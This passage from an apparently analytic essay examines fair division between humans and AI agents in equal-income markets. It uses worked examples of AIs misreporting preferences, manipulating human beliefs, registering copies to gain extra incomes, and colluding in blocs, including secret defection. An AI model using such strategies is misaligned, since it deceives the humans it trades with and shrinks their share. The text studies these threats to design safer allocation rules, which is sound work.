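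The most fragile condition may be that the human knows what it wants. The organiser finds the best bundle for the preferences the human reports, so the guarantees give little protection if the report is wrong. Suppose the human underestimates its need for compute and reports a spending share of 0.05 instead of its true 0.2. If the AI responds with its best report, the human gets a bundle worth 0.436 to it, which is below the floor of 0.5. The human would prefer the AI's bundle, which would be worth 0.453 to it. Even if the AI reported honestly, the human's bundle would be worth 0.487, slightly below the floor.

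The human's mistake raises the AI's utility to 0.753, more than the 0.638 it can get by misreporting to a well-informed human. An AI that could persuade the human to underestimate its needs would therefore gain more that way than from any false report of its own. Perrier's condition that nobody manipulates another participant's beliefs or preferences protects the human's floor as well as efficiency.

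### Sincere and strategic participants

*Sincere and sophisticated players in the envy-free allocation problem* (Velez, 2012) studies what happens when some participants, called sincere, always tell the truth and others exploit this. Unlike the two-good example, the model has indivisible objects and money. Each participant receives exactly one object and pays or receives some money, which is valuable outside the division.

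In one of his examples, Ann and Bob co-own a company and want to dissolve their partnership. The company is worth $1.2 million to Ann and $1 million to Bob. In every envy-free outcome, Ann keeps the company and pays Bob between $0.5 million and $0.6 million. If she paid less, Bob would rather be in her place, and if she paid more, she would rather be in his.

An arbitrator who doesn't know these valuations asks for them, gives the company to whoever reports the higher one, and sets the payment at a quarter of the sum of the two reports. If both are honest, Ann pays $0.55 million. If only Ann is honest, Bob claims the company is worth just under $1.2 million to him, which raises the payment to almost $0.6 million. Ann still doesn't envy Bob, but she would if the payment rose above $0.6 million.

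A rule that favours Ann doesn't help her. Suppose the arbitrator always picks the envy-free outcome that is best for Ann according to the reports. She can then never gain by misreporting, and if she reports the higher value, she pays half of what Bob reports. But Bob still claims just under $1.2 million and gets almost $0.6 million. Velez proves more generally that once it is common knowledge who is sincere, all envy-free rules lead to the same set of equilibrium outcomes. A human negotiator might therefore gain little by insisting on a more favourable envy-free rule if the AI knows that the human will report truthfully.

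Velez finds that strategic participants still cannot make a sincere one envious when there are more participants. Suppose three roommates share a house that costs $1,200 in rent. They value their favourite rooms at $500, $600 and $700, and each values the other two rooms at $400. If only the second roommate is strategic, that roommate's rent falls to about $267, while the first pays about $367 and the third about $567. At these rents, both sincere roommates are indifferent between their own rooms and the strategic roommate's, so the strategic roommate cannot gain any more without making at least one of them envious. In the two-good example, the AI stops well before that point because it would have to give up too much compute to push the price further.

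Every envy-free outcome in Velez's model is efficient, so Bob's false report wastes nothing. Ann values the company more and still gets it, and only the payment changes. This doesn't carry over to divisible goods, where an AI that moves prices usually changes how much of each good it receives.

Velez also asks what Ann would gain by being strategic too. If both she and Bob are strategic, any payment from $0.5 million to $0.6 million can result. Honesty costs her nothing if she expects the worst of these outcomes, and up to $100,000 if she is more optimistic. *Sincere and sophisticated players in an equal-income market* (Velez, 2015) extends the analysis to equal-income markets for objects and money. Strategic participants again take advantage of sincere ones, but the sincere participants usually do better than they could guarantee themselves regardless of what others report.

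### Is a division fair if nobody envies anyone?

Ann doesn't envy Bob, and the human in the two-good example doesn't envy the AI. If a division is fair whenever nobody prefers another's bundle, neither Ann nor the human has a complaint. A good argument for this view is that an honest AI that wanted to spend 0.6 of its income on compute would have left the human with the same bundle, and nobody would call that unfair. The human isn't entitled to a trading partner whose tastes suit them. Bogomolnaia and Moulin's example of a participant with flexible tastes showed that some participants gain nothing from trade even when everybody is honest.

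Requiring fair divisions to be efficient as well as envy-free would leave most of the human's complaint unanswered. Thomson notes that much of the early literature used "fair" in this sense, which would exclude the manipulated division in the two-good example because it is inefficient. But a division that gives the AI 0.842 of the compute and 0.25 of the land is both efficient and envy-free, and the human still gets only about 0.55.

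A more promising reply is that participants should have equal opportunities. Thomson describes a version of this idea, suggested by Kolm, in which everyone chooses from the same set of bundles. Nobody then envies anybody else, because each could have chosen what the others chose. People often defend the no-envy test as a consequence of equal opportunity. But a division can be envy-free even if the participants had very different opportunities, so passing the test doesn't show that their opportunities were equal.

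One can always make an envy-free division look like the result of equal opportunity by constructing a common choice set after the fact. The set could contain just the two final bundles, since each side prefers its own. Thomson therefore asks for a family of choice sets specified before anyone knows the participants' preferences. For any preferences, some set in the family must lead to choices that add up to the available stock, and the result must always be efficient. Equal-income budgets meet this standard under the usual assumptions. The manipulated division in the two-good example is inefficient, so no family that meets the standard could have produced it from the two sides' true preferences.

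Comparing the two sides' options makes the AI look like the disadvantaged party, even though the complaint is on the human's behalf. The AI chooses from a curve of all the bundles that a truthful human might leave behind at different prices, while the human chooses from a single budget line. The human wouldn't want the AI's options, because the best bundle on that curve for the human is an equal share, worth 0.5 to the human, whose current bundle is worth 0.548. The AI would like to buy freely at the human's prices, where 1 token would get it all the compute and a sixth of the land, worth 0.699 to it. It can't do this because asking for that bundle would raise the price of compute. Thomson also describes a test under which no participant may prefer a bundle from another's set of options. These two sets fail the test because the AI prefers a bundle from the human's set.

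The human's main complaint is that the AI decides which budget line the human faces. If they swapped roles, so that the human knew the AI's demand and the AI reported truthfully, the human would get 0.638 instead of 0.548. Thomson has a similar test, which a final division passes if it could have stayed the same had participants swapped their initial holdings. Equal shares pass because swapping them changes nothing. If the test also required swapping what each side knows about the other, the manipulated market would fail it.

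A similar concern helped to change how Boston assigns children to public schools. The old procedure rewarded parents who ranked schools strategically. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, found that some parents paid close attention to how many places each school had, while others ranked schools without much strategy. Many children who got no place could have got into a school on their list if their parents had ordered the list differently. The Boston School Committee voted to replace the procedure in July 2005, and Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues report that fairness between the two groups of parents was a critical argument in that decision. Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, modelled the old procedure and found that students who rank schools truthfully in effect lose their priority to those who rank strategically.

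The evidence from school choice is mixed. *Playing on a Level Field* (2018) shows that in large random markets where many students share the same priority, many sincere students prefer the old Boston procedure, while many sophisticated ones prefer its replacement. Some groups may even benefit from being sincere if others know they are. A skilled opponent doesn't always harm honest participants, so the harm has to be worked out for each procedure.

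The envy test cannot show whether Dworkin's auction ran as he intended. Heath (2004), in *Dworkin's auction*, argues on more general grounds that there is no conceptual connection between the envy test and the auction. In practice, a participant with market power can distort the auction without causing envy. In the earlier example where both sides need compute and land in fixed proportions, the AI's false report takes away all of the human's gains from trade. The resulting division is still envy-free and efficient, so an organiser who applied only Varian's two tests would approve it.

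## When both sides misreport

A human who knows the AI's tastes can misreport too, and each side then has to choose its report with the other's in mind. Economists call this a manipulation game. The participants choose what preferences to report, the organiser finds market-clearing prices as if the reports were true, and each participant judges the outcome by its true preferences. The reports form a Nash equilibrium if no participant can gain by changing only its own report.

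### Both sides report spending shares

In the two-good example, suppose each side reports only the share of its income that it wants to spend on compute. The true shares are 0.8 for the AI and 0.2 for the human. If the human reports honestly, the AI's best reply is 0.6. The human's best reply to 0.6 is about 0.31. Reporting this instead of 0.2 raises the human's utility from 0.548 to 0.559 and cuts the AI's from 0.638 to 0.586. The AI's best reply is then 0.657, and the human's best reply to that is 0.330. After a few more rounds, the reports settle at 2/3 for the AI and 1/3 for the human.

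To check that this is an equilibrium, hold the human's report at 1/3. An AI that reports b receives b/(b + 1/3) of the compute and (1 − b)/(5/3 − b) of the land. Its best report satisfies the same condition as in the one-sided case:

0.8 × (1/3)/[b(b + 1/3)] = 0.2 × (2/3)/[(1 − b)(5/3 − b)]

At b = 2/3, both sides of this equation equal 0.4. The human's problem is symmetric, and no other pair of spending shares is an equilibrium.

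| AI's report | Human's report | AI's utility | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (honest) | 0.2 (honest) | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 (honest) | 0.638 | 0.548 |
| 0.8 (honest) | 0.4 | 0.548 | 0.638 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.580 | 0.580 |

If the AI misreports, the human does better by misreporting too, but both sides then do worse than if both were honest. They lose about a quarter of their gains from trade, and nobody receives what they lose. Promising each other to be honest wouldn't solve this, because an AI that expected the human to keep the promise could get 0.638 by breaking it, and the organiser can't observe anyone's true preferences.

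Market prices wouldn't reveal the misreporting either, because compute and land both cost 1, as they do when everyone is honest. Only the amount of trade changes. Starting from equal shares, honest participants would swap 0.3 of the land for 0.3 of the compute, while the two who misreport swap only 0.167 of each.

### The lens of equilibria

If participants can report any preferences they like, many more outcomes become equilibria. Suppose both sides claim to need compute and land in equal amounts. A side that reports this buys an equal share at any prices, so the other side is left with an equal share whatever it reports. Neither side can gain by changing only its own report, so this is an equilibrium even though it eliminates all the gains from trade.

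The AI's monopoly outcome is also an equilibrium. Suppose the AI claims that a unit of land is always worth 1.5 units of compute to it. The human then can't get land for less than 1.5 units of compute, and does best by telling the truth. The human ends up with 0.548 and the AI with 0.638, as in the one-sided case. Knowing the AI's true tastes doesn't help the human against this report.

Leonid Hurwicz found the general pattern for two people and two goods. According to Thomson, Hurwicz first presented the result at Berkeley in 1974, and Safra cites it from a 1979 publication. Each participant starts with known holdings, here an equal share, and can submit any offer curve that strictly convex preferences could produce. A trade is an equilibrium outcome exactly when neither side trades more than it would truly want at that exchange rate. On a diagram, these outcomes fill the lens-shaped area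 between the two true offer curves. In the two-good example, both sides truly want to trade 0.3 at an exchange rate of one for one, so any trade from 0 to 0.3 at that rate can be an equilibrium, and there are more equilibria at other exchange rates.

Hurwicz set aside pairs of reports that lead to several market-clearing outcomes. In his 1979 paper on manipulation games, Thomson argues that the result doesn't depend on this restriction, because a participant can always adjust its report so that the outcome it prefers is the only one. He also notes that honest reporting is not an equilibrium, but that false reports can support the division that honest reports would produce as an equilibrium outcome. If both sides claim that compute and land are worth the same to them, neither can gain by making the two prices differ, and the honest division is among those that clear the market.

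Both sides like every outcome in the lens at least as much as an equal share. A strategic human is therefore guaranteed to do at least as well as with an equal share, just as a truthful one is, provided the two sides reach an equilibrium.

Otani and Sicilian's *Equilibrium allocations of Walrasian preference games* (1982) extended Hurwicz's result to some cases with more goods or more participants. Safra wrote a year later that the general case was still unclear. *Limit properties of equilibrium allocations of Walrasian strategic games* (1990) again found a large set of equilibrium outcomes whenever the number of participants is finite.

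Replacing the market with another rule may not shrink the set. Thomson (1984), in *The Manipulability of Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, compares the equilibria that different rules produce when everyone manipulates, and finds that all monotonic rules become essentially equivalent to the competitive market. A monotonic rule keeps selecting an allocation as long as no participant comes to like that allocation less relative to the alternatives. Under most of the non-monotonic rules that interest economists, the equilibrium reports make the starting position look efficient, as if no trade would help both sides.

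### What many equilibria mean for a weaker negotiator

The lens contains the AI's monopoly outcome, the human's monopoly outcome, the honest outcome and no trade. In equilibrium theory, each is stable once the two sides expect it, but the theory does not predict which one they will expect. Commitment, reputation and nerve can therefore affect the outcome.

The human can mirror the AI's monopoly report by claiming that a unit of compute is always worth 1.5 units of land. The AI's best response to that report gives it a utility of 0.548 and the human 0.638. But if both sides make their aggressive claims at once, the AI appears to prefer land and the human appears to prefer compute, so the organiser gives all the land to the AI and all the compute to the human. Each side needs some of both goods, so both get a utility of zero unless they can trade afterwards.

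This is a game of chicken. If the AI can convince the human that it has already submitted its aggressive report and can't withdraw it, the human's best reply is to report honestly and get a utility of 0.548. The side that can commit more credibly, or that has less to lose from a failed division, can expect the better equilibrium. A weaker negotiator could get the worse equilibrium even if it knew everything about the other side's preferences.

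The same problem arises if the two sides bargain over which equilibrium to play. Dávila and Eeckhout (2008), in *Competitive bargaining equilibrium*, propose a bargaining procedure that leads patient participants to the competitive outcome, but note that under other procedures the result depends on bargaining power or relative impatience. Under those procedures, an AI that can wait for decades would have an advantage over people who need land or energy now.

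With linear utilities, the range of outcomes is easy to calculate. Adsul and colleagues study the Fisher market game, in which buyers choose which linear utilities to report. They prove that with two buyers, both submit the same report in every equilibrium and the outcome is efficient. The first buyer does best in the equilibrium where both report the second buyer's true preferences, and vice versa.

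In the earlier example, one buyer values the two goods at 10 and 3, the other values them at 3 and 10, and each gets 10 if both are honest. In the equilibrium that is best for the first buyer, it gets about 11.05 and the second gets 6.5. The prices then match the second buyer's true values, so every bundle it can afford is worth the same to it as an equal share, and it gains nothing from trade. In a larger example from the same paper, one buyer has 7 tokens and the other has 3. The poorer buyer gets a utility of 7 if both are honest, but anywhere from 3 to 8.25 in equilibrium. The minimum of 3 is exactly 30% of what it would get from owning everything.

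With two buyers, the equilibria are efficient, so a mediator who privately advises each buyer what to report can't make both better off than in a given equilibrium. The mediator could still help them settle on an equilibrium. An equilibrium with three buyers can be inefficient. Adsul and colleagues describe a market in which two buyers are indifferent between the goods at the going prices, but each claims to want only one good. The third buyer ends up with 6.75 instead of 7.5, and the other two gain nothing from misreporting.

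These results depend on how the organiser breaks ties. When both buyers submit the same linear report, they claim to be indifferent between many bundles that they actually value differently. Adsul and colleagues assume that the organiser picks the tied division with the highest product of true utilities. A real organiser doesn't know those utilities, so the buyers would have to choose among the tied divisions themselves.

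### Why adding more people may not help

A single misreport matters less in a larger market if everyone else is honest, but the bad equilibria can persist when everyone misreports. In his 1979 paper, Thomson starts with a market of two people and two goods and copies each person k times. He proves that every outcome in the original lens remains an equilibrium for every k, with all copies of the same person receiving the same bundle.

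The no-trade equilibrium is the simplest case. If a thousand humans and a thousand AIs all claim to need compute and land in equal amounts, one participant who tells the truth finds nobody to trade with and still receives an equal share.

Thomson's proof covers the other outcomes by constructing reports that nearly cancel out. Let D be the demand curve that the buyer of a good reports in the original two-person equilibrium, and let S be the seller's supply curve. In the copied market, every buyer and seller instead reports

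D_k = [kD + (k − 1)S]/(2k − 1) and S_k = [kS + (k − 1)D]/(2k − 1)

A single buyer faces the supply of k sellers minus the demand of the other k − 1 buyers, which is kS_k − (k − 1)D_k = S. So however large the market is, the buyer has the same options and the same reason to misreport as the lone buyer in the original market.

Postlewaite and Roberts showed that the gain from misreporting vanishes in large markets if small changes in the reports lead only to small changes in prices. The reports Thomson considers break this condition, but he argues that economists shouldn't rule them out, because strategic participants might submit them. Safra proves that, under regularity conditions, there are also equilibria that approach the honest outcome as the market grows. The same large market can therefore have both good and bad equilibria.

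Restricting reports to spending shares makes a big difference here. With ten AIs and ten humans, each AI would report 0.79 in the symmetric equilibrium, and almost all the gains from trade would return. Thomson's bad equilibria require participants to coordinate on elaborate reports, so these equilibria seem unlikely among many strangers. They are more plausible among copies of one AI that reason alike.

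### How much welfare an equilibrium can lose

Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta (2016), in *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents*, measure the damage from misreporting using Nash social welfare, the geometric mean of all participants' utilities. They compare its maximum, which honest reports achieve for the types of preferences they study, with its value in the worst Nash equilibrium. Computer scientists call the largest possible ratio between the two the price of anarchy.

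For linear utilities, the ratio is at most 2. To see why when incomes are equal, we can suppose that any one participant in an equilibrium switches to an honest report about the goods it would receive under mutual honesty. It then gets the best bundle that 1 token can buy. If its bundle from the honest outcome costs c tokens at the new prices, it can afford 1/c of that bundle, so it gets at least 1/c of that bundle's utility. Its equilibrium utility must be at least as high, or it would have switched.

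The switch adds at most 1 token to the combined price of the goods that become more expensive. So c is at most 1 plus the cost of the same bundle at the equilibrium prices. Together, the honest bundles make up the whole stock, which costs n at those prices, so the values of c total at most 2n across all participants. The ratio of honest to equilibrium utility is therefore at most 2 on average, and its geometric mean is also at most 2, because a geometric mean can't exceed the ordinary average.

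Brânzei and colleagues also construct markets in which the ratio approaches 1.445. About 37% of the participants are specialists, who each want only one good. Nearly all the others can buy their own favourite good for very little, because almost nobody else wants it. They spend the rest of their money on the specialists' goods, which they barely value. The specialists lose about 63% of their utility, while the others gain almost nothing.

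The factor of 2 is less informative in a compact between two parties. Brânzei and colleagues prove that with concave utilities, every equilibrium gives each of n participants at least 1/n of the utility it would get from having all the goods. With two equal incomes, that is half, so neither side can fall below half its honest utility. The loss is much smaller in the two-good example, where honest welfare is 1.045 times welfare in the spending-share equilibrium and 1.21 times welfare in the no-trade equilibrium.

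For perfect complements, which participants need in fixed proportions, the worst ratio is n, the number of participants. Suppose each participant needs mostly its own favourite good and only a trace of the others. If they all report honestly, each gets nearly all of its favourite. If they all claim to need every good in equal amounts, each gets only 1/n of every good, and none can do better by changing only its own report.

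### Bidding money directly

In 1977, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different procedure, now known as the trading-post rule. Participants divide their tokens among the goods instead of reporting preferences, and each receives a fraction of a good equal to its fraction of the tokens bid on that good. When reports are spending shares, the equal-income market uses the same calculation, so the outcome of 0.580 for each side is also the trading-post equilibrium.

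The two procedures differ for other preferences. Brânzei and colleagues prove that the trading post's price of anarchy is at most 2 for all concave utilities. For perfect complements, a small enough minimum bid brings it arbitrarily close to 1. Without a minimum bid, an equilibrium may not exist, because participants may keep lowering their bids on a good in surplus.

They explain that a participant can change the price of a good only by spending on it, which doesn't alter how the others spend. In the earlier example where the AI needs two units of compute for every unit of land and the human needs the reverse, a false report in an equal-income market took away all the human's gains from trade. At a trading post, the AI bids 2/3 of its money on compute and 1/3 on land, and the human does the opposite. If the AI moves money towards one good, it gets less of the other, and it needs both. In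 equilibrium, each side therefore receives the bundle it would get if both reported honestly.

These guarantees require that at least two participants want each good, which may not be the case in a compact between two parties with very different needs. If only the AI wants a certain good, it can keep lowering its bid for that good and spend the money elsewhere.

In the trading post, the human also has to predict prices instead of leaving the purchases to the organiser. Suppose a human who needs compute and land in equal amounts splits their money evenly between them, but the AI wants only land and bids everything on it. The human gets all the compute but only a third of the land, so they can use only a third of the compute. In the equal-income market, the same human would have received half the land and enough compute to match it.

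### Complete information and unequal skill

A Nash equilibrium is easiest to justify if both sides know each other's preferences and can work out the consequences of their reports. Thomson leaves open how participants would reach an equilibrium, and suggests studying other decision rules, such as guarding against the worst case. Adsul and colleagues expect that, in practice, a buyer's report will mix its own preferences with its guess about the other buyer's. An AI with records of human purchases would probably make the better guess.

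Humans seem to be hurt more by lacking information than by lacking calculating ability. Finding the report of 1/3 takes only school algebra, but the human has to know that the AI truly wants to spend 0.8 of its income on compute. Suppose the human believes this and reports 1/3, but the AI shares the human's taste for land. If the AI replies with its best report, the human gets 0.488 and the AI gets 0.508. The human could have guaranteed at least 0.5 by reporting honestly. An AI that wanted land could therefore gain by convincing the human that it wanted compute.

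A more cautious human could misreport by less. A human who reports 0.25 gets 0.564 if the belief about the AI is correct and 0.498 if the AI shares the human's tastes, assuming the AI gives its best reply in both cases. This report achieves half the gain of moving from honesty to the equilibrium, at a much smaller risk.

The factor-of-2 bound for linear utilities holds whenever every participant does at least as well as it would by reporting honestly, given the others' reports, so it doesn't require equal skill. A truthful human meets this condition automatically, and so does an AI that misreports successfully. A human who misreports based on a wrong guess may not meet it, and two sides that both submit their aggressive claims and end up with nothing don't meet it either.

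## Many participants, copies and coordinated blocs

Equal incomes limit the share of the money that any one participant can hold. If eight billion humans and one AI each receive an income of 1, the AI holds about one eight-billionth of the money. With the tastes of the two-good example, its best false report would raise its utility by less than one part in a billion billion. Such a small share would also leave the AI very poor, and an AI with real bargaining power would probably refuse it.

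An AI can still be large in an equal-income market in three ways. A two-party compact gives it half the money. Rules that grant every copy of an AI its own income let the AI increase its share of the money by copying itself. And separate AIs, each with its own income and goals, can choose their reports together.

### Why a lone misreport stops paying

Postlewaite and Roberts proved in 1976 that a single consumer's gain from misreporting vanishes as a market grows in either of two ways. The first is replication, in which the market adds identical copies of everyone in it, so the mix of tastes never changes. In the second, the mix can change, but it must approach a limit at which market-clearing prices respond continuously to the reports. One report among n changes average demand by only about 1/n. If prices respond continuously, each participant therefore faces almost the same prices whatever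 it reports, and an honest report is best when prices are fixed.

In the two-good example, the gain shrinks roughly with the square of the AI's share of the money. As that share falls, the AI's best report moves closer to the truth, and any given change in its report also moves prices less.

Continuity can fail when a population has several sets of market-clearing prices. A tiny change in the reports can make one set disappear, and the organiser must then switch to another. A participant whose report decides whether this happens could move prices a lot, even in a market of billions. The Cobb-Douglas preferences in the two-good example rule this out because they always give a single set of market-clearing prices.

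The theorem covers one participant's incentive to misreport, so it leaves open what happens when everybody misreports at once. *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism* (2013) cites a result by Jackson and Manelli that, under some regularity conditions, the equilibria of a large market come close to the competitive outcome. The bad equilibria that Thomson found in replicated markets never come close to it, so they must violate those conditions.

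### Strategyproofness in the large

Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish turned the idea into a standard for judging rules, which they call strategyproofness in the large. Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier (2022), in *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies*, state it for a Fisher market in which each buyer has a budget of 1. A rule meets the standard if, for any positive amount, however small, and each type of buyer, there is a market size beyond which no misreport gains that buyer more than that amount. The equal-income Fisher market meets this standard if the supply of every good grows in proportion to the number of buyers.

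The argument relies on envy-freeness, which means that nobody prefers anyone else's bundle to their own. In a very large market, no participant can noticeably change what any type of report receives, so a human who claims to have an AI's tastes will get the bundle that goes to participants with those tastes. If the allocation is envy-free, the human doesn't prefer that bundle and gains nothing by lying. *Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova, 2026) attributes this reasoning to Azevedo and Budish and to earlier work by Jackson and Kremer. It notes as a limitation that Azevedo and Budish evaluate honesty on average, assuming that the other participants' reports are independent draws from one distribution.

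Echenique and colleagues remove the averaging, but for a different rule, which divides indivisible goods, such as packages of computing resources, by lottery. The organiser starts from a large reference population whose tastes it knows and finds an envy-free and efficient division for it. It then finds the weights on each type's utility that make this division the best one. The organiser applies the same weights to the actual reports and, if several divisions tie for best, picks the one closest to the original. In a large population, an honest report is then nearly optimal against the reports that others actually send, even if some of them are lying, as long as the overall mix of reports stays close to the reference population. Unlike an equal-income market, this rule requires the organiser to know that mix in advance.

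These results protect against a single participant changing its report while all other reports stay the same. Johansen (1977) argued in *Price-Taking Behavior*, a reply to Postlewaite and Roberts, that showing a price-taking system to be viable requires exploring every feasible deviation from price-taking. One such deviation is a bloc coordinating its reports. The members' reports are not independent draws, and if a tenth of the participants switch their reports together, the mix of reports can shift by a tenth however large the population is.

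### Thin markets for particular goods

A market can have billions of participants and still have only one buyer for a particular good. An AI might want to spend half its income on compute, which everybody wants, and half on a dataset that nobody else can use. Like the poor buyer in Chen and colleagues' Cobb-Douglas example, it can claim to care almost exclusively about compute and still get the whole dataset. This misreport raises its utility by about 38% with ten humans in the market and about 41% with ten billion.

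This doesn't contradict the large-market theorems. Peysakhovich and colleagues' definition requires the supply of every good to grow with the market, but there is only one dataset. Azevedo and Budish assume that every type of participant has a positive chance of appearing, so a large market will contain many participants with the same unusual needs. The first powerful AI might be the only participant with its needs.

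The harm to each human in this example is tiny, because the AI takes extra compute worth only half an income, and the loss is spread across ten billion people. Thin markets matter more when the organiser creates them. Peysakhovich and colleagues study taxes and subsidies that apply only to particular groups of buyers. They find that the market keeps its good incentives as long as the group grows with the market, a condition that a subsidy for a handful of buyers doesn't meet.

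### A bloc of K incomes among N humans

Let N humans and K AIs each have an income of 1, and let the AIs choose their reports together. Only the bloc's total spending affects prices, so we can assume that every member reports the same share b on compute. Truthful humans spend 0.2 each on compute, so its price is Kb + 0.2N, and the price of land is K(1 − b) + 0.8N. The bloc receives

compute = Kb/(Kb + 0.2N), land = K(1 − b)/(K(1 − b) + 0.8N)

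The condition for the best report is the same as for a single AI, and here it gives

b(Kb + 0.2N) = (1 − b)(K(1 − b) + 0.8N)

The squared terms cancel again, leaving

b = (K + 0.8N)/(N + 2K)

| Humans | AI incomes in the bloc | Bloc's share of income | Best report | Bloc's gain from misreporting | Each human's loss from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 1% | 0.79 | 0.01% | under 0.001% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 0.75 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
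| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 5.2% | 9.6% |
| 9 | 9 | 50% | 0.60 | 5.2% | 9.6% |
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 0.52 | 2.8% | 37% |

Multiplying N and K by the same number leaves b unchanged. Nine AIs acting together against nine humans therefore report 0.60, the same as one AI against one human or eight billion against eight billion. Large numbers protect the humans only if the AIs act independently. Nine AIs choosing their reports independently would each report about 0.79 in equilibrium, and the nine humans would lose less than 1%.

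*On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (Nag, 2025) proves a general version of this for a market-clearing procedure in which participants trade packages of goods. A Sybil is an extra identity that someone registers to look like several participants, and a principal is whoever controls a set of identities. Under standard regularity assumptions, the procedure is strategyproof in the large if and only if every principal's share of the identities shrinks to zero as the market grows. A principal that keeps a fixed share, say 10%, can still gain in the limit.

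The last row of the table shows that a bloc's gain is a poor measure of the harm to the human. A bloc with 90% of the income already gets most of both goods when it is honest, so it can gain only a little more, but that gain takes a large part of what the human has.

### Two harms from copying

If an AI registers nine copies and each receives an income, the human is worse off because there are ten claimants instead of two and because nine of them can act together.

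| AI incomes facing one human | Value of an equal share | Human's utility, copies honest | Human's utility, copies coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.606 | 0.548 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.189 | 0.119 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.012 |

With nine honest AI copies in the market, the human's utility falls from 0.606 to 0.189. If the copies coordinate their reports, it falls further to 0.119, close to the new floor of 0.1. Most of the loss happens without any lying, so a rule that made every participant report truthfully would not prevent it. The truthful outcome would also meet both of Varian's criteria, efficiency and envy-freeness.

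The human still does relatively well against honest copies because its tastes are rare. Most of the money is spent on compute, so land is cheap, and the human gets 1.9 times the value of an equal share. If the copies coordinate, they shift their reported demand towards land, which removes almost four fifths of the human's gains from trade. If each copy pursued its own gain without coordinating, it would hardly misreport, and the human would be left with about 0.187.

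An AI that cares about the total amount its copies control gains far more from an extra income than from a false report. With one income, lying raises the AI's utility only from 0.606 to 0.638. Nine honest copies together hold goods worth 0.909 to the AI, and nine coordinated copies hold 0.935. Each copy alone, however, gets only about 0.10. Copying therefore helps an AI that wants compute for a single large project, but hurts if each copy cares only about what it receives itself.

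### Envy inside a pooled bloc

The organiser gives each member of the bloc a bundle that costs 1, so a truthful human never envies a member when the market closes. But members can pool their bundles afterwards and share them out differently, and the human may then envy one of them.

With one human and nine coordinated copies, each copy receives about 0.107 of the compute and 0.094 of the land. The human would get a utility of 0.096 from a copy's bundle, compared with 0.119 from its own. If eight of the copies each give the ninth a thirty-second of their goods, the ninth has a quarter more than before. The human would get a utility of slightly over 0.12 from this larger bundle, so it envies the ninth copy.

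The average bundle in the bloc still costs 1, so the human doesn't prefer it to its own. The human does envy the favoured copy, so the result of the envy test depends on which bundle the human compares with its own. If the bloc is really one agent with nine names, the human should compare its bundle with all the bloc's goods, and it will envy the bloc very much.

### Whether separate AIs would stick together

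Separate AIs with their own goals have an incentive to defect from an agreement on what to report. When nine AIs face nine humans and the AIs all report 0.6, one AI that secretly switches to about 0.785 raises its utility by about 8%, more than the 5.2% each member gains from the agreement. The switch raises the price of compute by about 2.6%, which the others might notice. With 900 AIs and 900 humans, a similar defection raises the defector's utility by almost 10% and changes the price by only 0.03%.

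Firms can sustain collusion if they detect and punish those that cheat. In *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets*, Green showed that in a market with many participants, a single firm's actions are too hard to detect for this to work unless extraordinarily precise information is available.

That exception could matter for AIs, because AIs that could inspect one another's reports, or the code that generates them, would have much better information than firms usually have about their rivals. Copies that all want the same total have no reason to defect. An agreement among thousands of unrelated AIs that see only prices would be much harder to keep. How readily AI agents coordinate in practice is an empirical question.

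*Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* shows that members of a bloc can at most double their utilities, on average, by lying together, however large the bloc is. The bound compares their utilities with what the same members would get by reporting honestly, so it doesn't limit what an AI gains by registering those members in the first place.

### Markets with a few giants and a crowd

In the standard economic model of a market with a few large traders and many small ones, the small traders form a continuum, so numerous that no single one has any influence, and the large traders are called atoms. Shitovitz (1973), in *Oligopoly in Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, studied the core of such markets. An allocation is in the core if no group of traders could do better by trading only among themselves.

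Shitovitz found that two large traders of the same type are enough to restore full competition, meaning that the core contains exactly the competitive allocations. A plausible intuition is that if the two tried to extract more from the small traders, one could leave with some of them, offer them slightly better terms and still come out ahead. HET Website's *Atoms Revisited* calls this kind of result surprising and notes that Farrell had reached one in 1970 and Gabszewicz and Mertens another in 1971.

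For a compact, this suggests that two rival AIs would be much safer than one. But the core is defined on the assumption that any group can form and make binding agreements. Two copies that would never undercut each other act as a single large trader, so the result no longer applies. Small traders are also less protected in the core than in an equal-income market. Shitovitz shows that in any core allocation a small trader's bundle is worth no more than its initial holdings, and gives conditions under which it is worth no less. In an equal-income market, a truthful human always gets a bundle that costs exactly as much as an equal share.

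The answer changes if each large trader chooses its own strategy and nobody can sign binding agreements. *Oligopoly and Competition in Large Markets* (Okuno, Postlewaite and Roberts, 1980) is one paper that takes this approach. In the two-good example with two truthful humans and two AIs that choose their reports independently, each AI reports about 0.735. The humans lose 3.6% of their honest utility, compared with 9.6% if the two AIs act as a bloc, so rivalry between the AIs removes more than half of the harm.

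In *Existence and Optimality of Cournot-Nash Equilibria in a Bilateral Oligopoly with Atoms*, Busetto, Codognato and colleagues (2018) study a two-good market in which large and small traders each choose their strategies separately. They prove that an equilibrium is efficient if and only if it is a competitive outcome. A large trader in their model therefore can't move the outcome away from the competitive one without causing some loss that benefits nobody.

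### Gaining by changing who takes part

Thomson (2012) shows in *New variable-population paradoxes for resource allocation* that a bloc doesn't always want as many participants as possible, even though an extra income is so valuable in the two-good example. In one of his examples, three participants divide 240 units of each of two goods in an equal-income market. The first two mostly want good B and the third mostly wants good A.

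| | With all three present | After the second withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| First participant (A, B) | 60, 86.7 | 101.25, 195 |
| Second participant | 10, 103.3 | none |
| Third participant | 170, 50 | 138.75, 45 |
| First and second together | 70, 190 | 101.25, 195 |

The second participant gives up its entire claim, and the first then receives more of both goods than the two had together. They can split the goods privately so that both are better off. This works because the withdrawal removes much of the demand for good B, whose price falls from three times that of good A to a quarter of it.

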